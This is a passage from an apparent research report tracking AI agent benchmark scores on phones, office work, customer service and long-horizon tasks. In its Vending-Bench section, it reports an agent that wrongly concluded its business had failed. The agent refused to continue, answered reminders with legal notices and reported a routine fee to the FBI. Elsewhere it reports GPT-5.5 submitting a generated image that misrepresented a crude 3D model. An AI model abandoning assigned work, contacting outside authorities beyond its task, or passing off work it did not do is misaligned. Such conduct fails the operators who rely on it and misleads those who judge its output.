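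Selection is unlikely to explain all of it. Claude Fable 5, which was not one of the two calibration models, scored 21.4%. Its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 40% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard and 52.6% in OpenAI's table. Even the lower of these results is nearly double Fable 5's score.

### Why there is no single rate

The measured pace of improvement depends heavily on the version of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra came out about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, and both models have scores on three sets of tasks. Vals AI ran the tests on version 2.1, and the other scores come from OpenAI.

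| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.8% | 87.3% | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 | 0.84 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 | 1.84 |

Progress appears to have almost stopped on version 2.1, but scores on the science tasks rose sharply. The difference is smaller on the log-odds scale, though the largest gain is still 14 times the smallest.

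One could link the versions through models tested on both, as statisticians link price indices when the basket of goods changes, but the link from 2.1 to 3.0 would be imprecise. If 3.0 were harder by the same amount for every model, the six models above would all have fallen equally in log-odds. Their falls instead range from 2.32 to 2.93. That 0.61 difference equals about four months of progress at the pace of the Claude models on OSWorld-Verified, so the estimated rate would depend on which model served as the link. Each further version would add another such error.

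Scaffolds also complicate the comparison. Buchanan and colleagues report that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to the plainer Terminus 2 can lower its score on version 2.1 by up to 29.9 points.

Since version 4.0, the benchmark's version numbers have shown which scores remain comparable. When the first number changes, agents must run the tasks again. When the second changes, only the grading is different, so the team can regrade old attempts. A change in the third leaves the scores valid. Versions 4.0 and 4.1 should therefore differ only in grading. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 64.8% on 4.0 and 65.8% on 4.1.

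Running older models on each new version, as METR did when it revised its own tasks, would make the links between versions stronger. But the 3.0 results published at launch include no model from 2025, and such tests are expensive. A single evaluation of Claude Fable 5 on the 70 science tasks cost $14,200.

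## How fast did agents improve at operating mobile phones?

Agents passed the human success rate on AndroidWorld, the standard phone benchmark, in autumn 2025, about 16 months after its release. The best reported score rose from 30.6% in May 2024 to 97.4% in October 2025. However, other researchers re-tested several agents and got lower scores than the developers had reported. On MobileWorld, a harder successor, the top score on tasks that need only the phone's own apps rose from 55.6% in December 2025 to 82.1% in July 2026.

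### Sending a text message

Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, wrote 116 task templates for 20 apps, including a calendar, a recipe collection and the phone's settings. The apps run on an emulator, a program that imitates a Pixel 6 phone. One template reads "Send a text message using Simple SMS Messenger to {number} with message: {message}". A test of this task goes as follows:

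1. The benchmark picks a random phone number and message and inserts them into the instruction.
2. It sets the phone's clock to a fixed afternoon in October 2023 and empties the database of text messages.
3. The agent opens the app, starts a message, enters the number and text, and taps the send button. It can see a screenshot, the accessibility tree or both.
4. When the agent stops, a program searches the database for a message with the right number and text.
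5. The benchmark empties the database again.

Because the program reads the phone's stored data, the same check works for any number and message.

The random values can make a task easier or harder. In an expense-tracking app, the "Housing" category is visible at once, but "Food" appears only after scrolling, and the first agent never discovered that it could scroll sideways. That agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% with three sets of random values. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that AndroidWorld varies details such as names and dates but not the look of the apps, and that it doesn't automatically check that every random version can be completed.

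The first agent used GPT-4 Turbo in a scaffold that made the model review the effect of each action. It completed 30.6% of tasks when given only the accessibility tree, and 25.4% when it also received labelled screenshots. The human baseline of 80.0% comes from two software engineers, who had one attempt at each task. Most of their errors were misreadings or slips, such as typing the wrong file extension, so a careful person could score well above 80%.

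### Why matching a recording was not enough

Earlier phone tests, such as Android in the Wild and AndroidControl, compare a model's actions with recordings of people using apps, rather than having the model operate a working phone. After each action, the test moves on to the next recorded screen, whatever the model proposed.

This method penalises correct alternative routes, but it can also overstate a model's ability. *AndroidReality* (2026) points out that such tests cannot assess recovery from errors, because the model never sees the results of its own mistakes.

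An agent can also score high on single steps and still finish few tasks. Wizwand, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists top AndroidControl scores of about 95% when the model receives an instruction for each step and 76% when it receives only the overall goal. An AndroidWorld task takes about 14 steps. An agent that chose correctly 95% of the time and could never undo a mistake would finish 49% of 14-step tasks, and at 76% it would finish 2%. Real agents can undo some mistakes and would do better, but a test based on recordings can't measure by how much.

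### From 30% to a doubtful 97%

The table separates single models from agent frameworks, which here include single models with extra planning and memory. Developers reported these scores for their own systems. LLM Reference lists the score for Holo4-27B, which ran in its developer's scaffold. The last score in the table comes from *Coati* (2026).

| Date | System | Kind | What it receives | AndroidWorld |
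|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | M3A with GPT-4 Turbo | Framework | Accessibility tree | 30.6% |
| Jan 2025 | UI-TARS (72 billion parameters) | Single model | Screenshot | 46.6% |
| Mar 2025 | V-Droid | Framework | Accessibility tree | 59.5% |
| May 2025 | Seed1.5-VL | Single model | Both | 62.1% |
| Aug 2025 | GUI-Owl-7B | Single model | Screenshot | 66.4% |
| Sep 2025 | AutoGLM-Mobile (9 billion) | Single model | Both | 80.2% |
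| Oct 2025 | mobile-use | Framework | Both | 84.5% |
| Oct 2025 | DroidRun with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Framework | Both | 91.4% |
| Oct 2025 | AGI-0 | Framework | Screenshot | 97.4% |
| Jan 2026 | MAI-UI-235B | Single model | Screenshot | 76.7% |
| Sep 2026 | Holo4-27B | Single model | – | 85.1% |
| Nov 2026 | Coati | Framework | Accessibility access | 86.5% |

AutoGLM-Mobile completed 93 of the 116 tasks in late September 2025, about the same as the human rate. A few days later, mobile-use clearly exceeded the human rate. AGI-0's score, reported in mid-October, corresponds to completing all but three tasks.

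Several of these scores look too high. For *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran several agents in their own copy of the environment. MAI-UI-8B, a smaller version of the model in the table, completed 51.7% of tasks in each of four runs, while its developers had reported 70.7%. GUI-Owl-7B averaged 61.0%, about five points below its reported score. Differences in set-up may explain part of these gaps. Scores for the FinalRun framework also varied widely with the test conditions. Its developers reported 76.7% with GPT-5, Lim and colleagues measured 71.6% with Gemini Flash 3.0, and Coati's developers measured 59.9%.

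Coati's 86.5% is an average of three trials, which makes it more reliable than most scores in the table, though its developers ran the test. Coati completed 81.9% of the tasks in all three trials. That figure would be about 65% if it were equally likely to fail every task, so its failures must be concentrated on the same few tasks. The best agents therefore have somewhere between 3% and 14% of AndroidWorld's tasks left to solve. The benchmark has only 116 tasks, so chance can move a score near 86% by about six points either way, and it can no longer rank strong agents reliably.

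Success on AndroidWorld's 20 apps may not carry over to others. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) moved AndroidWorld's task templates to other apps with the same purpose. For the note-taking templates, the average success rate ranged from 52.1% in one app to 17.9% in another.

### MobileWorld

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) responded to these high scores with *MobileWorld*, a benchmark of 201 harder tasks. The tasks take 27.8 steps on average, compared with 14.3 on AndroidWorld, and 62.2% involve more than one app, compared with 9.5%. The benchmark adds shopping, workplace chat and social media, using open-source apps whose databases the grading program can read.

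In 45 of the original tasks, the agent must ask the user for missing information. One instruction, for example, is to email "Hello" to Kevin, whose address is not stored on the phone. As in OSWorld 2.0, a language model plays the user. In another 40 tasks, the agent must use outside tools along with the phone's apps, for example to fetch a file from GitHub and send a summary of it to a colleague.

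GPT-5, paired with a small model that located buttons on the screen, had the best first score, 51.7%. The best single model reached 20.9%. Agents that were good at using apps did not always ask for help when they needed it. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5 on the ordinary tasks but completed only 24.4% of those that required a question, while GPT-5 completed 62.2%. Gemini 3 Pro asked an average of 0.36 questions per task, compared with 1.11 for GPT-5.

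Later results cover only the ordinary tasks, which don't require the agent to ask questions or use outside tools. The 2026 scores come from *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* and *Trace2World*, and the dates are publication dates.

| Date | System | Kind | Ordinary MobileWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | Specialised model | 26.3% |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5 with UI-Ins-7B | Framework | 54.0% |
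| Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Ins-7B | Framework | 55.6% |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | General model | 67.5% |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | General model | 70.1% |
| Jul 2026 | Qwen-UI-Agent (27 billion) | Specialised model | 82.1% |
| Oct 2026 | Kimi K3 | General model | 74.4% |
| Oct 2026 | UI-Venus-2-27B | Specialised model | 76.1% |

These scores are from runs of at most 50 steps per task. With 100 steps, Qwen-UI-Agent reached 85.5%. Its developers at Alibaba have an advantage on MobileWorld because it is their own benchmark, according to their earlier *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025). But general models from other companies also scored well above the best results of December 2025, so most of the improvement is probably real.

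### iPhones and real phones

Agents do much worse when they have to work out a user's habits. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 26 iPhone apps built around one fictional person, Jordan Avery, whose messages, payments and travel plans match across the apps. Of the 133 tasks, 60 involve two to eight apps, and 46 depend on patterns in Jordan's data. In one of those 46, the agent must find Jordan's most common route in a taxi app and request a ride along it.

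The first results, from June 2026, depended heavily on what the agent could see:

| Model | Input | All tasks | Several apps | Jordan's habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screenshots | 26.3% | 20.0% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screenshots and accessibility tree | 51.9% | 36.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Screenshots | 28.6% | 18.3% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Screenshots and accessibility tree | 46.6% | 35.0% | 34.8% |

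In one task, Opus 4.6 had to order food and then post in a team chat. It got stuck on a small control for confirming payment when working from screenshots and used all 50 steps, but it finished in 22 with the tree. The comparison slightly overstates the value of the tree, because the runs with it also had commands for opening apps directly. An ordinary iPhone agent would have neither, since Apple provides this information only through developer software on a Mac. The screenshot scores are therefore closer to what a user would get. They also reflect the 50-step limit, as Opus 4.6 averaged 49.4 steps on the tasks about Jordan's habits. The models tested are older than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, so newer ones may do better.

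Alibaba's team tested agents on real Android phones, using 409 everyday tasks in 104 mostly Chinese apps with live accounts and content. Qwen-UI-Agent completed 92.2% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 84.7%. All three scored higher than they did on MobileWorld. But the team excluded attempts that failed because of expired logins, CAPTCHAs or network faults, which a real user would also have to deal with.

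Comparing the first and latest scores can be misleading on *AndroidDaily* (2026), another benchmark that uses real phones. The best initial result was 62.0% in May. In July, Alibaba's team reported 97.5% for Qwen-UI-Agent and more than 92% for four general models from different companies. Such a large jump by so many models at once suggests that the two teams ran or graded the test differently.

### Phones compared with desktops

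Agents passed the human rate on AndroidWorld about two months before they passed it on OSWorld. The best AndroidWorld scores rose by about 3.7 percentage points a month, or 0.19 in log-odds, until DroidRun reached 91.4%. OSWorld scores rose by about 2.9 points a month, or 0.14 in log-odds, from April 2024 to September 2025, although the benchmark changed during that time. Agents may not have improved faster on phones, however. Repeat tests of other agents make it plausible that DroidRun's score was ten points too high, in which case the two rates in log-odds would be equal.

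The best score on MobileWorld's ordinary tasks rose by 0.19 in log-odds a month between December 2025 and July 2026, a similar pace to the Claude models' 0.15 a month on OSWorld-Verified.

General models are still better at short desktop tasks than at MobileWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, about 16 points above its MobileWorld score, while Qwen-UI-Agent does slightly better on the phone tasks. MobileWorld may be harder for a model without special training on phones.

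### Why small models did well

A phone shows less at once than a desktop, and most AndroidWorld tasks need only a few kinds of action in a single app. A small model can learn these well without much general knowledge. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, averaged 66.0% in Lim and colleagues' tests, about the same as Google's much more general Gemini 3.1 Pro at 65.5%. But the prompt was written for a different model, which may have lowered Gemini's score.

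Phones are also easy to train agents on. An AndroidWorld emulator needs only 2 GB of memory, and the benchmark's checks can double as rewards for reinforcement learning. To train Qwen-UI-Agent, Alibaba's team ran about 10,000 simulated environments at once and also used more than 100 physical phones. The same training may work better on phones than on desktops. *PACT* (2026) applied one training method to both and reached 69.0% on AndroidWorld but 44.2% on OSWorld.

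The early specialist models had narrow skills. GUI-Owl-7B reportedly scored 66.4% on AndroidWorld but completed only 7.7% of MobileWorld's ordinary tasks, far fewer than the frameworks built on general models. Qwen-UI-Agent's later score suggests that training on longer tasks can close this gap, at least for a 27-billion-parameter model.

Specialised models can still be worse than general-purpose ones at recovering from mistakes, which the old recordings could not test. Lim and colleagues restored phones to the moment after an agent's first error and let other agents take over. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B completed 62.5% of these tasks from a clean start but only 36.2% after the error, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 61.5% to 58.3%.

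## Did scores rise more slowly on simulated office work and customer service?

Scores on office work started lower than those on web and desktop tasks and stayed low for longer, but began to rise quickly in 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, the best published success rate was 2.5% in October 2025, about 4% in mid-June 2026 and about 16% in July. In customer service, by contrast, agents were already close to the maximum score on the newest part of the main benchmark in 2025.

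### Returning a water bottle

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents as customer service staff for an online shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, uses tools to read and change a database, and has to follow a written policy. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and the agent can take at most 30 actions per task.

In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can't have both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. A successful attempt goes roughly as follows:

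1. The agent identifies the customer and finds her order.
2. It looks up the prices of the cheaper pet beds and chairs.
3. It works out that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. It tells her both amounts, gets her confirmation and processes the return.

A program then compares the final database with the only correct one and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. An agent that processed the return without asking for confirmation would break the policy but still pass.

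GPT-4o had the highest initial scores, 61.2% on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. The airline's rules are more complicated, with baggage allowances that depend on membership level and cabin class. When Yao and colleagues removed the rules from the prompt, GPT-4o's score fell by 22.4 points on the airline tasks but only 4.4 on the retail tasks, so it had mostly been relying on common sense for the retail tasks.

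### Succeeding eight times out of eight

A shop needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and average this ratio over all tasks:

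C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *c*. For a task with nine successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 9/45, or 20%.

GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was just under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its average success rate of 61.2% would have given a pass^8 of only 2%. If it had always passed the same tasks and always failed the others, pass^8 would have been 61.2%. GPT-4o was therefore dependable on some tasks and unpredictable on many others.

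In more than half of the failures that Yao and colleagues examined, the agent got a detail wrong, such as choosing the wrong lamp from a long list, or gave the customer wrong information or left some out. In a quarter, it took the wrong kind of action. In most of the rest, it dealt with only part of the request, for example by correcting the address on one order when the customer wanted it corrected on all of them.

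The successor, τ²-bench, adds technical support for a telecom company. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the simulated customer can also use tools in these tasks, so the agent may have to guide the customer through steps that it cannot carry out itself. In the first tests, in June 2025, every model completed fewer than half of the telecom tasks. Two months later, GPT-5 scored about 97%, according to its launch announcement, and GPT-5.2 reached almost 99% in December. An agent with a 97% chance of success on every task would still have a pass^8 of 78%.

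### A software company with simulated colleagues

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm with its own code repository, shared files, project planner and chat service. The agent has a browser, a terminal and a code editor, and can message colleagues played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 175 tasks cover several kinds of office job. In one finance task, the agent fills in part of a US tax form and has to ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions.

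Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points. The partial score for a task is

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *F*,

where *F* is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In one project management task, the agent moved unfinished work to the next planning period (2 points) and notified the people responsible (1 point). It then downloaded the project's code but failed to run a program that measures how much of the code the tests cover, which earned 1 point out of 2. It never wrote the report or dealt with the manager's feedback, worth another 3 points. It had earned 4 of 8 points, so its partial score was 0.25.

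Among the older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing 24.0% of the tasks. With a newer version of the same scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 26.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 30.3%. Gemini's partial score, which gives half its weight to finishing a task, was 39.3%. Without that bonus, Gemini earned about 48% of the available points on average.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
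|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 69 | 30.4% | 37.7% |
| Project management | 28 | 35.7% | 39.3% |
| Human resources | 29 | 24.1% | 34.5% |
| Data science | 14 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Administration | 15 | 0% | 13.3% |
| Finance | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Other | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Gemini completed 11 more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and eight of them were in software engineering or human resources. There were only 12 finance tasks, so one more success raises the finance score by about eight percentage points. Scores in the smaller categories are therefore weak evidence of progress.

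Agents sometimes failed in ways a person would be unlikely to. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, and the agent ended the task without contacting her. Other agents could not close a welcome pop-up on the file-sharing site. One that couldn't find the right person in the chat service gave another user that person's name.

Scores on TheAgentCompany rose slowly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.3 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Claude's OSWorld score more than doubled, though on different versions of that benchmark. No 2026 model appears to have a published score on TheAgentCompany, so its results end before most of the progress on desktop tasks.

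### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that people had been paid to do, mostly freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include product designs, animations, architectural plans and data analyses. Each has a written brief, input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

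Three human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Each project is scored pass or fail, so an almost acceptable floor plan gets no credit.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Its successful projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. One agent, for example, delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

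The later rates below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of projects.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
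| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1% in early July. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), that figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. The later figure of 15.8% is consistent with the full set of 240 projects.

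商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026) reported that in mid-June, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, which runs the benchmark's human evaluations, did not expect agents to improve quickly. The new results showing the jump came out within three weeks.

Part of the rise came from a more generous set-up. The three newest models worked in their developers' own coding scaffolds, with a tool for operating graphical programs, and had up to 24 hours per project. A separate critic agent inspected each piece of work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more. The published rates don't show how much each change contributed.

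The projects also leave out some common parts of office work, such as teamwork and discussions with a client. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores on such tests rise, but think the tasks are too self-contained to show that agents could take over whole jobs.

### Workflows across many applications

Toolathlon, released in October 2025, has 108 tasks that require agents to use tools from several applications, such as email, spreadsheets and online shops. The best model in the first tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed just under 39%. According to the launch announcement for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 completed about 46% and GPT-5.4 about 55%. That is a gain of roughly 0.3 in log-odds over three months, or 0.1 a month. Between the same two models, scores rose much more on OSWorld-Verified and less on WebArena-Verified.

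Scores on AutomationBench, a test of professional workflows, have risen faster. OpenAI published these results in September 2026, using each model's highest score across all reasoning settings.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 18.1% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.4% | 23.3 | 1.16 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 17.4% | Claude Fable 5.1: 31.4% | 14.0 | 0.78 |

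In about two months, OpenAI's models gained more here than on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and far more than on BrowseComp. Because two developers' models improved so much, a trick specific to one company is less likely to explain the rise.

### The same models on simpler tasks

GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, both have scores on the Remote Labor Index and three simpler benchmarks, which allows a comparison over the same six months.

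| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop) | 47.3% | 86.0% | 38.7 | 1.92 |
| BrowseComp (search) | 65.8% | 87.4% | 21.6 | 1.28 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 15.8% | 13.3 | 1.99 |
| WebArena-Verified (web) | 65.4% | 71.3% | 5.9 | 0.27 |

Scores on the freelance projects appear to have risen by only a third as many percentage points as scores on the desktop tasks. In log-odds, the two gains are about equal, and both are much larger than the gain on the website tasks.

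The figure for freelance work is the least certain of the four. GPT-5.2 completed only six projects, so chance alone could put the true gain anywhere between about 1.1 and 2.9. Fable 5 also benefited from the better set-up in July. Progress on the freelance projects may therefore have been slower than on the desktop tasks, but it was very probably faster than on WebArena-Verified.

### Are the tasks simply harder?

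Office tasks are longer, and the median freelance project took a person about 350 times as long as the median OSWorld task. But length doesn't explain which projects agents fail. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates rose slightly as projects took people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it.

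A better explanation is that agents were bad at checking visual and interactive work. An agent has to open a 3D model in the right program and look at it from several sides to find its faults. GPT-5.5 once used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom and submitted it, but the actual 3D model was crude and malformed.

An automated judge had similar trouble. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older agents, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. Relying on that judge would have made progress on the benchmark look much faster than it was.

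TheAgentCompany's results also suggest that the kind of work affects models' scores more than how hard people find it. Models did better at software engineering than at administration or finance, which require less specialised knowledge but more reading of scanned documents, chatting with colleagues and filling in spreadsheets.

### What all-or-nothing scoring hides

Strict scoring lowers these scores. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the leading agent completes 45.9% of the tasks but averages a score of 77.4%. *EverydayBench* (2026) counts an attempt as a pass only if it scores at least 85% overall and no part of the work falls below a minimum. Across all attempts, 32.3% passed, and the two best agents tied at 54.55%.

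All-or-nothing scoring can also hide progress at first and exaggerate it later. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 70% to 80%, the share of finished projects rises from 3% to 11%. At 90%, it reaches 35%. Real requirements are not independent, but results on the Remote Labor Index fit this pattern. Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare agents' work directly, and newer models generally beat older ones even when all of them completed less than 3% of the projects, so agents were improving before the automation rate rose much.

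Strict scoring can't fully explain the slow progress. OSWorld and τ²-bench also give no credit for unfinished tasks, yet their scores rose quickly.

### Did developers concentrate on other skills?

Xu and colleagues suspect that scores rose more slowly on simulated office work and customer service. Prominent benchmarks rewarded coding, and public code was plentiful, while most administrative and financial records were private. This would explain why agents scored higher on software engineering in their simulated firm.

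Later results are consistent with their suspicion. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional environments, and it scored more than twice as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench. But Astra also scored nearly three times as high as Sol on Terminal-Bench-Science, so a general improvement could also explain the AutomationBench gain. Determining how much the office training contributed would require testing a version of Astra without it.

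### Old scores and missing tests

Scores appeared to rise slowly partly because new models weren't tested promptly. In mid-June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 still had the best published rate on the Remote Labor Index, although GPT-5.5 had been available since at least April. The sudden jump in July therefore combined several months of progress.

The gap is larger for TheAgentCompany. Programs and a language model do the grading, so human evaluators are not the obstacle, and a full run of Gemini 2.5 Pro cost only about $700. Later researchers have instead built on its simulated firm. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), for example, did so to test agents with a much larger set of tools. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found a similar gap in tests of research agents, where almost all the results came from models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

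Gemini's 30.3% is therefore probably a poor guide to what agents could do in an office by late 2026. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave newer models tasks from their own workplace, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the grading criteria on average. That is a partial score on different tasks, so it can't be added to TheAgentCompany's record, which only a new run of the original 175 tasks could extend.

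## Can agents stay coherent over very long tasks?

In February 2025, the testing company Andon Labs put nine language models in charge of a simulated vending machine, and every one stopped acting coherently in some runs. By September 2026, the best models could run a harder version of the business for a simulated year and end with about 30 times their starting money. There is less evidence from real shops, and it is less favorable.

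Coherence here means keeping goals, facts and plans consistent over hundreds or thousands of actions, when each action is easy on its own. Most agentic benchmarks are too short to test this. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), a slide by Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs listed OSWorld tasks at about 30 turns, hard Terminal-Bench tasks at 175 and the current vending simulation at 2,000. Agents completed fewer of the longer tasks on OSWorld 2.0, but those workflows were also complicated, unlike stocking a vending machine.

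### One machine and 2,000 messages

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine business in which an agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders stock from them by email. It gives written instructions to a second model, which does the physical work of filling the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

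A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which takes 5 to 10 hours and about 25 million tokens. It ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. At each step, the model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. It has to save anything older that it wants to keep in a notepad, a store of labelled entries or a searchable database.

Each model had five runs. One person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, also did it once, for five hours.

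| Agent | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person | $844 | – | 67 (end of the run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money in only three of its five runs, so those three must have averaged nearly $3,400. In its worst run, it sold nothing. o3-mini made money in four runs, and its narrow lead over the human participant may only reflect extra time, since the participant got through just 67 simulated days. A single human run also can't show how much people vary, though the participant thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played.

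Net worth also overstated how well some agents performed. In its most successful run, Claude kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its own storage, so much of its net worth was in unsold goods.

### A late delivery and a report to the FBI

Most of the breakdowns began with the same small mistake. The agent assumed that an order had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in the wholesaler's email, but orders often came later in the day. The agent then told its helper to fill the machine, the helper replied that there was nothing to put in it, and the agent started looking for an explanation.

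Claude's shortest run, which covered about 18 simulated days, went like this:

1. The agent failed to stock the machine because its order was still on the way.
2. It misremembered the rules and believed that ten days without a sale would end the business.
3. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced that it was closing the business.
4. It noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and reported this to the FBI as a cyber financial crime.
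5. It refused to continue, and answered each automatic reminder with legal notices or declarations that the business was dead.

The agent still had $476 by its own count, and it could have solved the original problem by waiting for the delivery email. A small risk of error at every step would ruin some long runs anyway, but this agent made a recoverable error permanent by basing every later decision on it.

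Other models failed less dramatically. In its worst run, o3-mini kept writing for about 1,300 messages that it would move on to the next day, without calling the tool to do so. Models rarely recovered, but after hundreds of useless messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash reread an old email, inferred from its date that the goods had arrived, and began selling again.

### Was a full memory to blame?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that a full context window (the stretch of text that a model can take in at once) did not explain the failures. Language models do tend to do worse as their input gets longer, but Claude's sales continued for another 51 days after its 30,000-token memory filled up, which took 51 days on average. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

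That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even so, a full memory may not be why models stop selling, because a model that writes a lot each day both fills its memory and reaches the message limit in fewer simulated days.

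Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini agents memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. This counts against the idea that the agents failed because they had forgotten too much. But the experiment used one small model and five runs per setting, and results varied widely between runs.

### A simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* replaced the first version in late 2025. Each run now simulates a full year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late, trusted wholesalers go out of business and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock no longer counts.

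Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, averaged just under $5,500, according to Futurism. The table lists selected models from three other developers in order of release. The average balances come from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). All the results date from September 2026 or earlier.

| Developer | Oldest | | | Newest |
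|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: $7,524 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 | GPT-6 Astra: $15,515 | GPT-6 Sol: $14,428 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: $8,018 | Opus 4.7: $10,937 | Opus 5: $11,182 | Opus 5.5: $9,235 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: $35 | Grok 4.5: $3,887 | Grok 4.6: $9,047 | Grok 4.7: $10,537 |

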